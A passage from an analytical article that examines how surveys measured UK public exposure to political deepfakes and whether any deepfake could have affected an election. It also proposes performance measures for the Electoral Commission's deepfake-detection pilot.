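Press reports blurred the distinction between deepfakes and other AI-generated content. Cooke's article begins by saying that 16.5 million adults "saw political deepfakes". That figure is 30% of the adult population, but the sentence leaves out the words "or AI-generated". Demos said that deepfakes were "already flooding people's social media feeds". That may well be true of AI-generated political content, but the poll can't show how much of it was meant to deceive.

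Opinium and the Commission also surveyed different people at different times. Opinium's sample covered the whole UK, including Northern Ireland and parts of England with no election, and was surveyed in the last week of the campaign, when memories were fresh. The Commission's surveys asked about particular elections. Someone who had seen a fake of Trump in April could reasonably mention it to Opinium but not in a survey about a council election. People who answer online polls may also spend more time online than average.

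The results may also differ because the surveys handled unsure respondents differently. In the Demos poll, 39% said they weren't sure, and Ofcom found 46% unsure about deepfakes in 2024, according to Full Fact. A question that offers only "yes" and "no" pushes these people to pick one, which could easily move the result by ten points.

All of these figures rely on people's reports of what they think they saw, and people are poor at telling fakes from real recordings. During the 2024 campaign, social media users suspected that Mark Matlock, a real Reform UK candidate, did not exist because his photograph looked AI-generated. An audio clip in which Starmer seemed to say that he hated Liverpool was probably fake, but Full Fact could not tell whether the maker had used AI, careful editing or an impressionist, so it may not have been a deepfake.

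When real sightings are uncommon, even a small error rate can produce more mistaken sightings than correct ones. For example, if 5% of people saw a deepfake and 60% of them realised it, 3% of all people would have correctly identified one. If 8% of the other 95% mistook something else for a deepfake, that would add mistaken sightings by 7.6% of all people.

- Correct reports: 60% of 5% = 3%
- Mistaken reports: 8% of 95% = 7.6%
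- Total: 10.6%

The survey would produce a figure close to the Commission's, but 72% of the people counted in it would be mistaken. These numbers are invented, but a survey could measure the real error by mixing short descriptions of clips that circulated with descriptions of clips that never existed, and asking people which they remember. If 8% say they remember a clip that never existed, a similar result for a real clip is little evidence that people saw it.

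### How ten clips could reach one person in ten

The pilot counted the deepfakes it found, while surveys measure how many people saw one. A single clip can have millions of viewers, so a large share of the public can truthfully say they have seen a deepfake even if very few exist.

Imagine a country of 40 million adults in which each clip reaches a share *r* of them. If the audiences overlap only by chance, the share of people who see at least one of *n* clips is:

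1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A clip that 400,000 people see reaches 1% of the country. Ten such clips with independent audiences together reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The table shows how many clips it takes to reach about 10%.

| People who see each clip | Clips needed |
|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 |
| 400,000 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 84 |

A fake of a party leader could plausibly reach 400,000 people. One post of the Starmer clip had passed 400,000 views by 1 July 2024, though some of those will have been repeat views.

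Real audiences overlap more than this, because the same politically interested people see most political clips. If all the viewers came from a group of 6 million, 4 million of them would have to see a clip to produce a 10% exposure rate. That would still take only about 16 clips with 400,000 viewers each, rather than ten.

The ten items the Commission referred almost certainly did not reach four million people, since Rangarajan said they had no great effect. Most of what voters remembered was probably content the pilot would not have referred even if it had found it, including satire, labelled AI videos, still images, and fakes of politicians who were not standing. Voters will also have seen some clips in private groups, which the system could not search.

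The Demos figures fit this explanation too, despite their size. If there are 55 million adults, 16% is 8.8 million people with at least six encounters each, and the other 14% had at least one. Taken literally, that is at least 60 million encounters in a month. Sixty clips with a million views each would produce that many, and a few popular parody accounts could supply most of the clips.

Full Fact's monitoring gives a rough independent check. The charity's tools covered more than a thousand candidates, and it published more than 15 fact checks in five weeks. If hundreds of convincing fakes of candidates had appeared in public posts, Full Fact would probably have found many of them, although hostile fakes from anonymous accounts are easier to miss.

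### From seeing a fake to changing a vote

A deepfake changes a vote only if a voter sees it before voting, is influenced by it, and then votes differently or stays at home. Exposure surveys measure at most the first of these conditions. They count people who only laugh at a fake of Farage and people who see it after posting their ballots.

Experiments can test whether a fake influences people who have seen it. In the most relevant work, by Clark and Lewandowsky, faked confessions often influenced viewers even after a warning. However, participants were judging one person's guilt rather than choosing between parties they had supported or opposed for years.

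The AI-written arguments that Gallegos and colleagues tested also changed people's opinions, but they are less like deepfakes, and an opinion on one policy is usually easier to change than a vote. Neither experiment measured votes in a real election.

A closer test would show a randomly chosen group a clip of a fake remark by an invented candidate with a party label, show everyone else a harmless clip, and ask both groups how they intend to vote, once straight away and again a week later. The second answer matters more, because an effect that fades in a few days would rarely change a result unless the clip appeared just before polling day. Researchers could not ethically run this test with a real candidate during a campaign.

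Even a small effect could matter in a council ward. In an invented example, 600 of a candidate's supporters see a fake of that candidate, 30% of them believe it, and 10% of the believers change their plans:

600 × 30% × 10% = 18 votes

If all 18 voters stay at home, the candidate's lead falls by 18. If all 18 switch to the runner-up, it falls by 36, because each switch takes a vote from the candidate and gives it to the runner-up. A candidate who would have won by 25 votes still wins in the first case but loses in the second. The same 18 votes would make no difference in a ward with a lead of 500, or to a party that is far ahead nationally.

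### Testing the claim that no UK election has been affected

Commission officials have said that a deepfake has yet to "meaningfully affect" a UK election. Rangarajan said it at the launch, and Sam Hartley, the Commission's director of policy and research, had said much the same at the University of Glasgow on 7 April, according to Carman.

To show that a deepfake changed a result, someone would need good evidence on several points:

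- how many eligible voters in the area saw the clip before they voted
- how those voters behaved compared with similar voters who did not see it
- whether the difference was larger than the winning margin.

Platforms hold much of the evidence on who saw a deepfake, including viewers' rough location. Its effect on votes is harder to measure. If a party does worse in the wards where a fake spread, the fake may be responsible, or its maker may have chosen wards where the party was already in trouble. Opinion polls rarely cover a single ward, and a change in a national poll could have many causes.

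A fake that tells people not to vote would be easier to study. Polling staff mark off each voter on the register, so researchers could compare turnout in the affected area with similar areas nearby. The comparison would be more reliable if the clip had spread in some neighbourhoods and not others for a reason unrelated to politics, such as a platform removing it earlier in one place.

No evidence of this quality seems to exist for any British deepfake. Full Fact cites research by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, which found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation in the UK in 2024 and "no conclusive evidence" that such tools had affected election results. Full Fact thinks any single fake is unlikely to sway a significant number of voters.

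The Commission's claim is therefore very probably right about who won the 2024 general election, since Labour's majority was far too large for 16 clips to explain. It is also plausible for the national results in May 2026, but much less certain for individual seats. Nearly 5,000 council seats were contested in England, some wards are decided by a handful of votes, and nobody appears to have checked whether a fake circulated in the closest ones. A national survey would not detect an effect of 18 votes. It would be more accurate to say that no case is known than that there has been none.

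If "meaningfully" refers only to who wins, it leaves out serious harm to people and to trust. Pornographic deepfakes targeted female politicians in 2024, and Full Fact warns that such abuse may put other women off entering politics. An analysis of votes would miss anyone who decided not to stand because of it. CETaS also found that some users were confused about whether election content was real, even when it had been verified as fake.

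In the Scottish Election Study, people who were more worried about deepfakes, AI-generated fake news and similar threats were less satisfied with how democracy was working in Scotland, even after controlling for age, gender, social grade, party and views on independence. Carman cautions that a single survey can't show whether the worry or the dissatisfaction came first. People who already distrust the system may be quicker to believe that someone is manipulating it. Reform UK's voters were the least worried and Labour's the most, so concern about deepfakes depends partly on which side people think is under attack.

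### Measures for a repeat of the pilot

An election without a damaging deepfake is poor evidence that a detection system works, because perhaps nobody tried to spread one. A repeat of the pilot needs measures of how well the system performed. As of early December 2026, the Commission has published little of this information.

| Measure | What to report | Public for the 2026 pilot? |
|---|---|---|
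| Coverage | Posts analysed on each platform, and how many contained audio or video | Only the total of about three million posts |
| Time to warning | Time from the first post to the candidate being told | No |
| Misses | Share of planted test deepfakes that the system failed to flag | No |
| Wrong flags | Flagged items that analysts judged to be genuine | No, only the total of 147 flagged items |
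| Removals obtained | Requests made, clips removed, and how long removal took | No, only ten referrals to platforms or police combined |
| Reach before action | Views when the Commission acted, and final views | No |
| Public exposure | Share of voters who recall a deepfake | Yes, for England and Wales |

Rangarajan has given a numerical target for only one measure, the three-hour warning, as Ball reports. An average time would hide the slowest warnings, so the Commission should publish those times and the share of warnings that met the target. These figures would cover only the deepfakes that the system found, so a system that caught three easy clips within an hour and missed twenty others would still score perfectly.

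The Commission would need to report the rates of missed deepfakes and wrongly flagged genuine content at the same detection threshold, because a supplier could lower either rate by moving the threshold, which would raise the other.

The Electoral Commission (2026) already surveys candidates after elections, and it could use the survey to find deepfakes the pilot missed at little extra cost. It could ask candidates whether anyone had circulated a fake video or recording of them, and request a link or copy if they have one. If even 1% of 25,000 candidates had a genuine example, that would be 250 people, far more than the ten referrals would suggest. Some candidates would be mistaken, but analysts could check the copies without the pressure of an approaching election.

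The number of removals should be reported as well as the percentage, because the Commission may make only a few requests. The Irish removal rate for electoral disinformation, about 15% by the figures in The Irish Times' *Online platforms did not remove disinformation posts during 2025 presidential election* (2026), is a useful benchmark. But if platforms removed three clips out of five, the success rate would be 60%, while the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95% because the sample is so small. A short list of requests and outcomes, without candidates' names, would be more informative than a percentage alone.

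A clip's reach before a response shows whether that response came in time to matter. Suppose one clip has 5,000 views when the Commission warns the candidate and finishes with 8,000, while another has 90,000 at the warning and finishes with 95,000. Both warnings might have met the three-hour target, but the second came after the clip had received nearly all of its views. Final views alone can't show how many views the response prevented, because the first clip might have stopped at 8,000 anyway.

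The exposure surveys would be more useful if the Commission published its question and used the same wording in England, Scotland and Wales. It could also ask separately about parody, labelled AI content and recordings that seemed intended to deceive, and ask whether the person shown was a candidate. This would give a figure for deceptive fakes of candidates, the first that anyone could fairly compare with what the software found.
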